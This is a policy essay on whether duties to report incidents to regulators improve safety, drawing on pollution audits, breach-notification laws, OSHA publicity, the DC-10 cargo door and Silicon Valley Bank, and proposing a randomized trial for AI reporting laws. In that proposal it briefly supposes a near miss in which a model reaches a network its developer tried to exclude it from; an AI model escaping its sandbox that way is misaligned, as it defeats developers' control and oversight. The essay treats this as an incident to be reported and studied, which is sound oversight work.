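Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits a year and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. All the plants still had to submit audits to the same regulator.

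Under the old arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than the measurements would usually cost, so some auditors were probably inventing them. Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

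Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new arrangement had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as having a plant's electricity cut off, for the worst polluters.

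This is strong evidence that reports to a regulator can change what companies do. Publicity is an unlikely explanation, since the reports went only to the plant and the regulator. But the experiment measured the effect of making reports honest, not of introducing a duty to report. Plants in the two groups submitted audits at similar rates, 70% in both years under the new arrangement, and 74% then 64% under the old one. The researchers also introduced random assignment, higher pay and repeat measurements together, so the effect of each is unknown.

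The comparison group is also informative because its plants had a legal duty to report but were not reliably checked. The regulator considered the audits so inaccurate that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Around 30% of plants submitted nothing in a given year, even though they risked closure. Some of these had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them.

California's arrangement for AI is even weaker, because developers write their own reports and SB 53 doesn't provide for anyone to verify them. In Illinois, developers will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. Duflo and colleagues' results suggest that a state agency should assign and pay the auditors instead.

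### Companies that reported themselves

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied voluntary disclosure, which is closer to notification. They compared US facilities that had reported their own violations to regulators with similar facilities that had not. The facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance.

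In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that these facilities had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with worse records.

Regulators also began to scrutinize the disclosing facilities less. An agency that inspects less will find fewer violations even if nothing has improved, so the fall in abnormal events is better evidence of improvement than a fall in recorded violations would be.

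The main difficulty is that the facilities chose to disclose. A manager who has decided to clean up a plant is more likely to disclose past violations, and the plant might have improved just as much without the disclosure. Researchers can match facilities on their records, but they can't observe a manager's intentions. A mandatory law also applies to companies that would never have volunteered. If those companies resemble the facilities with troubled histories, the study gives little reason to expect that reporting would improve them.

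### Telling victims, and telling the state

All 50 US states adopted laws between 2003 and 2018 that require companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated the laws' effect using consumers' reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The data covered all 50 states in six-month periods from 2002 to 2009. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated 5.7%, with a 95% confidence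 interval of roughly 2% to 10%.

Such laws might work in two ways. Victims who are warned can freeze their credit or close accounts, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send warnings. The study measures the combined effect.

There are reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The FTC's data did not identify which thefts began with a breach, so the model used all reported identity theft. The authors cite an estimate that breaches cause at most 35% of known cases. For the total to fall by 6.1%, thefts caused by breaches would have to fall by at least 17%. A drop that large seems unlikely because many people ignored the notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people eligible for free credit monitoring used it. Stricter laws also had no larger effect than weaker ones.

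Later data weakens the case further. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied 2005 to 2019 and found no significant fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. Identity theft fell from 2005 to 2010 but showed no significant change over the whole period.

Breach counts are a poor measure here, because a disclosure law can raise them by revealing hidden breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood partly addressed this by leaving out breaches they knew of only through state attorneys general, and still found no effect.

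Both studies also had an imperfect comparison group. A breach law protects a state's residents wherever the company is based. An Oregon retailer that lost Californians' data had to notify them under California's law even before Oregon had one. Many companies in the comparison states were therefore already following another state's law for some of their customers, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

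Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, comes closer to testing a duty to notify a regulator. Some states require companies to report a breach to the attorney general or a similar official as well as to affected customers. Kesari compared each of these states with a mix of states without the requirement, weighted so that the mix had followed a similar path before the requirement took effect. Annual identity theft reports then fell by 10.67 per 100,000 people, or 9.58%, relative to the comparison. Kesari notes that an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff also linked notice to regulators with less identity theft.

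This result is encouraging for mandatory notification, but it does not isolate the effect of confidential notice, because customers still received their letters and six states publish the notices on the attorney general's website. Kesari's model adjusts for residents' age, race, education, internet access and credit card use, but not for a state's other breach rules. If a state tightened several rules together, the estimate could include the effects of all of them.

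Notifying a regulator could also be effective only because the regulator then acts. Attorneys general can seek penalties, compensation for consumers and orders to improve security, and a group of them won a $148 million settlement from Uber over a breach. Cal OES has no such powers under SB 53, so the estimate may apply better to Illinois, where the attorney general will receive every report, than to California.

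Two of Kesari's other results bear on how lawmakers write a duty to notify:

- **Reporting clocks.** Identity theft reports fell by 9.32% in states that set a fixed deadline for telling consumers, rather than requiring notice "without unreasonable delay." The EU's legal standard for AI incidents is similarly vague. But Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite result.
- **Minor events.** Reports rose by 4.91% in states that made companies disclose a breach even if they had concluded that it posed little risk. Kesari suggests that companies elsewhere may have improved their security while investigating whether they qualified for an exemption.

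The exemption for low-risk breaches also offers a way to study confidential notice. In some states, a company that uses it doesn't have to tell customers but must still report its investigation to the attorney general. In others, it doesn't have to tell anyone. Comparing the two groups of states would come close to isolating the effect of telling only a regulator, but Kesari's estimates combine the two groups.

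### When the regulator already knew

In other studies, the regulator already had the information, and only what everyone else learned changed. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, examined a rule that made some US mine owners include their safety records in the financial reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The mine safety regulator already had these records, and anyone could look them up. The researchers compared mines whose owners had to file reports with the SEC to mines whose owners did not.

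After the rule took effect, mines in the first group received fewer safety citations and had fewer injuries, though their workers also became less productive. Share prices and mutual fund holdings suggested that investors had become more aware of mine safety. The regulator had already been notified of the same information, and it had been published on a website, so the improvement in safety must have come from putting it where investors would see it.

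Press releases had a similar effect on workplace safety. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, began issuing releases about facilities it had fined heavily. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the threshold was $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

A facility fined $41,000 probably differs little from one fined $39,000, but only the larger fine led to a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, therefore compared what happened at other facilities after fines just above and just below this threshold. The study covered about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

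Each press release led other facilities to comply much better and have fewer injuries. JLC's *Study*, a trade-press summary, puts the improvement in compliance at 73%. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. The American Economic Association notes in its summary that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect.

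### Why publicity is a different cause

OSHA had inspected and fined the facilities on both sides of the $40,000 threshold. Because it knew about the violations in both groups, its knowledge cannot explain the difference between them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that telling a regulator about violations improves compliance by 5%, and that telling the public adds another 15%. Johnson's method would detect only the 15%, however large or small the effect of telling the regulator. The study is therefore strong evidence that publicity improves compliance, but it is no evidence for or against confidential notice. The mine study has the same limit. In the breach studies, customers and regulators often learned of a breach together, so the results combine the two effects.

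Publicity also works through people who would never see a confidential report. Unless they hear about an incident, workers can't threaten to leave over it, investors can't sell their shares in response, and other developers can't learn from a rival's embarrassment. A confidential report can change conduct only through the regulator's response, the company's expectation of that response, or the work of preparing the report.

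| Setting | Who received the information | Who checked it | Result | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Regulator | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings | Emissions down 0.21 standard deviations | More honest reports under an existing duty |
| Voluntary disclosure | Regulator | Regulators, but with less scrutiny afterward | Better compliance and environmental performance | Disclosure combined with a commitment to self-policing |
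| Breach notice to the state | Regulator and customers; the public in six states | Attorneys general could investigate | Identity theft reports down 9.58% | Adding a regulator to the recipients |
| Breach laws in general | Mainly customers | No systematic check in the studies | Down 6.1% in one study; no lasting change in another | Having a breach law |
| Mine safety records | Investors | Regulator already held the records | Fewer citations and injuries | A more prominent place of publication |
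| OSHA press releases | Public, including workers | OSHA had inspected the facilities | Compliance up 73% at other facilities | Publicity |

The clearest improvements came where someone other than the company had verified the information. Breach laws rely more on companies' own statements, and whether the laws work is "far from settled," according to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024). These settings differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it is not encouraging for SB 53, which provides for neither independent verification nor prompt public disclosure.

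### A test for AI reporting laws

Comparing states would not work well for AI. The few companies that train frontier models sell them nationwide, so a developer that changes its practices for California will probably change them everywhere. Johnson's method would not work either, because too few developers have revenues close to the $500 million threshold. Legislators or regulators would have to create a comparison deliberately.

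They could do so within each company. Suppose a new law covered near misses, such as a model reaching a network from which its developer had tried to exclude it. When a developer started a training run, a series of tests or an internal deployment, the regulator would randomly assign that project to one of three rules:

- **Record only:** the developer logs near misses but doesn't report them.
- **Confidential notice:** the developer also reports them to the regulator, which keeps the reports secret.
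- **Published notice:** the regulator also publishes each report, with the developer's name, after 30 days.

Comparing the record-only projects with the confidential ones would measure the effect of notifying a regulator, and comparing the confidential projects with the published ones would measure what publicity adds. Staff would need to know the rule from the start, since a duty can prevent incidents only if people expect it to apply.

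The number of reports would be a useless outcome measure, because record-only projects would file none. The regulator would assign and pay auditors to examine a random sample of logs from all three groups. They could count near misses, time how long staff took to contain them, and check whether the same failure recurred within 90 days. In Gujarat, the researchers did not share their measurements of comparison plants with the regulator, so that measuring would not become another form of enforcement. Researchers running an AI trial could do the same until it ended, except where someone was in danger.

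The regulator could test the effect of verification by randomly choosing half the projects in the two reporting groups and checking their reports against the logs. If confidential notice worked only in that half, officials would know to fund inspectors before asking for more reports.

The trial would need many incidents. Suppose 40% of near misses recur within 90 days in record-only projects, and confidential notice reduces that to 30%. Researchers would need about 350 near misses in each group, or more than 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If notice halved the rate to 20%, they would need about 80 per group. Incidents at one company tend to resemble each other, so the trial would need more near misses than these estimates suggest. SB 53's current trigger covers far too few incidents for such a trial.

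A developer could distort the results by moving its riskiest work into record-only projects, so the regulator should assign the rule only after the developer has described the project, and should forbid later changes. Publicity could also look less effective than it was, because engineers who fixed a sandbox in response to a published report would probably fix it for every project, including record-only ones.

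New York is the most likely place for such a trial because its new office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, though it might still need legislation to name companies. California could run a simpler version if legislators relaxed the confidentiality of reports. Developers would report every covered incident to Cal OES, which would publish a random half of the reports after 30 days and the rest after two years. This would measure the effect of prompt publication but not the effect of confidential notification, because every developer would still notify the state.

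## Investigations of cases where the regulator had been told

Investigations of accidents and bank failures show in unusual detail how regulators respond to warnings, because investigators can read the letters, draft orders and ratings that officials wrote after learning of a danger. A warning leads to a repair only if officials have the legal authority to order one, enough staff to pursue it, and the willingness to act before harm occurs. Someone then has to check that the company made the repair.

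### The DC-10 cargo door

On the evening of June 12, 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 with 67 people aboard took off from Detroit for Buffalo. Five minutes later, near Windsor, Ontario, its rear cargo door blew off at about 11,750 feet. The hold lost its air at once, and the pressure above pushed part of the cabin floor down into the hold. Control cables ran through the floor beams, so the pilots lost the use of the rudder and one of the three engines. They landed safely, and 11 people had minor injuries.

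Notification worked as intended when a door failed on an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor. The airline told the NTSB's Chicago office about 80 minutes later, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973). An investigator reached the scene before dawn.

Investigators soon found the cause. When the door closed, electrically driven latches were supposed to swing past the point where air pressure could force them open, and pins would then hold them there. On this flight the latches stopped short. The outside handle should not have closed without the pins in place, but a ramp worker forced it with his knee. Tests showed that about 120 pounds of force was enough. Forcing the handle could also bend the mechanism enough to turn off the cockpit warning light.

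On July 6, the NTSB sent the FAA two recommendations. The first was to modify the door so that its handle could not physically close unless the pins were engaged. The second was to add vents between the cabin and the rear hold, to reduce the load on the floor if a door blew off again.

The NTSB could only recommend these changes, but the FAA could require them by issuing an airworthiness directive. A directive is legally binding, and aircraft that don't comply by its deadline cannot legally fly.

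### An agreement instead of an order

The FAA had drafted an emergency directive but never released it. According to the FAA's later account, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, proposed sending airlines service bulletins instead, and the agency agreed. The bulletins recommended modifications but did not legally require them.

FAA head John Shaffer had settled the matter by telephone with Jackson McGowan of McDonnell Douglas, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's 1976 television program *Air Safety*. Shaffer recalled on the program that they had expected every aircraft to have the fix by that Friday evening.

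In a July 7 letter to the NTSB, reprinted with its report, Shaffer described a less ambitious plan. He wrote that airlines were inspecting the doors and would make two modifications within 300 hours, and that the FAA would consider further changes, but complete venting might not be feasible. Several aircraft still lacked modifications eight months after the manufacturer's bulletin, according to congressional records cited in Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*.

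In October 1973, McDonnell Douglas published a more thorough redesign of the lock. The NTSB later concluded that the redesign would achieve what the agency had recommended in 1972, but airlines did not have to install it.

On March 3, 1974, nearly 21 months after the Windsor accident, Turkish Airlines Flight 981 left Paris for London. The rear cargo door blew off at about 11,000 feet, the floor collapsed, and the pilots could not regain control. The aircraft crashed into a forest 77 seconds later. All 346 people aboard died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 TC-JAV, Sunday 3 March 1974*.

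The FAA ordered changes to the door three days later. The NTSB called this the FAA's first mandatory action on the problem and noted that it still fell short of the 1972 recommendation (*Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29*, 1974). The FAA required the more thorough redesign on March 22. In a later directive, it ordered stronger protection against floor collapse on all wide-body aircraft then in service.

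### Whether an order would have prevented the crash

The FAA says a directive in 1972 might not have saved Flight 981. A McDonnell Douglas bulletin called for a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle. Maintenance records listed the plate as fitted to the Turkish aircraft, but McDonnell Douglas had not fitted it. Time reported that three inspectors had signed for the missing work. If the FAA had ordered the same modification, it might have accepted the same false records.

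That objection is sound but incomplete, because the NTSB had asked for a more thorough change than the support plate. After the crash, the FAA inspected the DC-10 fleet to see whether airlines were following its instructions. An inspector who had opened the Turkish aircraft's door before the crash could have seen that the plate was missing. A prompt directive backed by inspections would probably have made the crash much less likely, though it might not have prevented it.

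The French commission that investigated the Turkish Airlines DC10 crash found that no effective correction had followed the Windsor accident. *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, from France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, summarizes the commission's advice that airworthiness directives should take precedence whenever safety is at stake. The commission wanted regulators to use them whatever the financial consequences.

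The FAA had prompt notice, legal authority and a draft order, so it mainly lacked the willingness to issue the order. Time suggested that McDonnell Douglas may have opposed a directive to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress later accused the agency of a "sluggishness that approaches an indifference to public safety," according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

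The Secretary's Task Force on the FAA Safety Mission (1975), which the transportation secretary had appointed, was more forgiving. It did not want to suggest that the FAA had been negligent, but it urged the agency to strengthen its technical staff and to audit whether it had acted promptly on the NTSB's recommendations.

More reports would not necessarily have helped. Before the Windsor accident, McDonnell Douglas had received more than a hundred reports from airlines that had trouble closing the door. If the company had been required to pass these on, the FAA would have known how common the problem was. But Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that FAA inspectors already knew that a cargo hatch had blown off during certification tests in 1970. After Windsor, the agency knew exactly how the door could fail and still chose to rely on the manufacturer.

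### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Bank supervisors can examine a bank's records and question its managers at any time, without waiting for an incident report. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that this access doesn't guarantee that problems are corrected in time.

The bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value while customers withdrew deposits. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. California's bank regulator closed the bank on March 10.

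The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct that April. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings (formal notices that a bank must fix a problem) when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Twelve were in the more urgent of two classes, and one of those had been open since June 2020.

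| Date | What supervisors recorded or did |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Noted weak management of interest rate risk in three annual examinations, but gave only advice |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings about the board, internal audit and risk management |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
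| November 2022 | Issued a finding that the bank's interest rate models were unreliable |
| March 2023 | Were still preparing an enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

Supervisors had identified several of the weaknesses that destroyed the bank, although they recognized the interest rate danger late. Their ratings did not reflect what they had found. After the six liquidity findings in November 2021, they left the bank's liquidity rating at satisfactory. Colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory that July, and staff questioned whether it was reasonable to change a rating so soon.

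Supervisors received a clearer warning after July 2022, when stricter rules began to apply to the bank because of its size. The bank then repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. The shortfall violated a federal regulation, and the review concluded that supervisors should have demanded an immediate remedy. Instead, both they and the bank treated it as an "operational" matter.

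### Why supervisors waited

The Federal Reserve had the authority to take enforcement action, but its staff were slow to use it. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fix its risk management, liquidity planning and other weaknesses. Supervisors in San Francisco oversaw the bank, but an enforcement action against a bank of this size needed approval from staff in Washington. In practice, a change of rating usually needed their approval too.

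Staff also told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, though no written policy required this. The Federal Reserve found that in one case in 2021, staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they believed policymakers would not pursue it.

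Staffing contributed to the delay. From 2016 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervision workforce shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. When Silicon Valley Bank moved into a group of larger banks in 2021, the team supervising it grew from about eight people to 20, but the new team needed time to learn about the bank. More examiners might have spotted the interest rate problem sooner, but it is not clear that they would have sped up the enforcement agreement, which concerned problems that staff had already documented.

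The review also blames a 2018 law that loosened rules for midsize banks, and the way the Federal Reserve applied it. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes this and blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases instead. The disagreement doesn't change the main lesson about notification, because both sides accept that supervision failed.

It is unclear whether faster action would have saved the bank. Its board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. In April 2022, after the bank had exceeded one of its own limits on interest rate risk, managers changed an assumption about its deposits instead of reducing the risk. An order in August 2022 would probably have come too late to prevent many of the losses, but it could have made the bank prepare emergency funding. The Federal Reserve thinks this preparation would have made the failure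 more orderly but probably would not have prevented it.

### Prompt corrective action

Congress had already limited bank supervisors' freedom to wait when a bank runs low on capital. In the 1980s, regulators let many failing savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, which often made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, which requires restrictions on a bank once its capital falls below set levels.

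Capital is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund have to. Regulators compare it with the bank's total assets and with a risk-weighted total in which riskier assets count for more. The table shows two of the ratios they use.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of total assets | Main consequences |
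|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No restrictions under the rule |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; faces limits on dividends, growth and expansion |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or a merger; executive pay is restricted |
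| Critically undercapitalized | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Same separate test | Regulator must generally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has $85 million in capital and $1 billion in risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8.5%. A $10 million loss reduces the ratio to about 7.5%, which makes the bank undercapitalized. It must notify its regulator within 15 days of a material event that would put it in a lower category. It then generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital and cannot pay a dividend in the meantime. These rules apply even if the examiner trusts the managers and would prefer to give them another year.

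This rule combines automatic notification with automatic consequences, and some evidence suggests that it affected banks before they got into trouble. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001), in *The impact of FDICIA and prompt corrective action on bank capital and risk*, found that after the law passed, banks raised their capital ratios without taking on offsetting credit risk. A bank that wants to avoid the restrictions has good reason to stay well above the limits. However, the economy was recovering and new international capital standards were taking effect in the same years, so the rule may not explain the whole increase.

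The rule performed much worse in the financial crisis that began in 2007. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the GAO found that every bank that came under the rule because of low capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that never went through the process. The GAO explained that capital is a lagging measure. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear first, and by the time capital falls below the limit, a bank may be beyond rescue. Regulators were able to act on those earlier signs, but did so inconsistently.

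Silicon Valley Bank had a more extreme form of the same problem. In August 2022, supervisors gave its holding company the highest rating for capital. Most of the losses on the bank's securities did not count against its regulatory capital because it had not yet sold those securities, so the rule gave supervisors no reason to intervene before the run began.

A trigger based on liquidity could have worked about eight months earlier, when the bank began failing its withdrawal tests. But the bank ran those tests itself, and its managers switched to less cautious assumptions that concealed some of the risk. An AI developer could do the same if a law tied compulsory restrictions to risk indicators that the developer designed. Someone outside the company would need to set the test or check the result.

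### The warnings that nobody investigates

Cases like these make notification look less effective than it is. Investigators study crashes and bank failures, but they seldom study the far more common cases in which a company fixed a problem after a regulator asked about it. Suppose regulators receive 1,000 warnings and companies correct 950 of the problems. If five of the other 50 end in disaster, investigators will write five reports on disasters that regulators had been warned about, even though 95% of the warnings led to a correction.

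Even these two cases included some success. Many airlines voluntarily made the changes in McDonnell Douglas's bulletins and retrained the staff who closed the doors. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank since 2019, and 31 remained open, which implies that the bank had resolved about 23. Time reported an NTSB estimate that about half of the board's recommended design changes became airworthiness directives. This suggests that the DC-10 case was far from unique, but also that the FAA often turned recommendations into orders.

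Investigators also know, with hindsight, which warning came before the disaster, while officials at the time had to pick it out from many others. Banks similar to Silicon Valley Bank had roughly ten open findings each, and most of those banks survived. These investigations are therefore good evidence of how a warning can fail to produce a correction, but not of how often that happens.

### What the recipients of AI reports can do

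Cal OES is in a weaker position than the FAA was in 1972, because SB 53 gives it no authority to order a repair. The NTSB has no such authority either, but Cal OES also lacks the NTSB's investigators. New York's office can require more information, which would help it understand a danger but would not by itself correct one.

The AI Office has the authority, but its small staff limits how much it can do. Its evaluation unit of 36 people has to cover all the systemic-risk models on the European market, while the Federal Reserve had 20 people supervising Silicon Valley Bank alone.

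The AI Office's willingness to act is harder to judge in advance. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that it will at least ask questions, but whether it would restrict a popular model is unknown. Like the FAA in the 1970s, it belongs to a government body that promotes the industry it regulates. A company under investigation will probably offer to fix the problem itself. The offer may well be sincere, and accepting it may be faster than issuing a legal order. The DC-10 case suggests that officials who accept should also set a deadline, inspect the result and have an order ready in case the company misses the deadline.

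Under prompt corrective action, a fall in a bank's capital triggers compulsory restrictions. A report does not trigger such restrictions under any of the three state laws or the EU's rules for systemic-risk models. Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because it gives national authorities seven days to act, but it applies only to high-risk systems and lets the authorities choose the measures.
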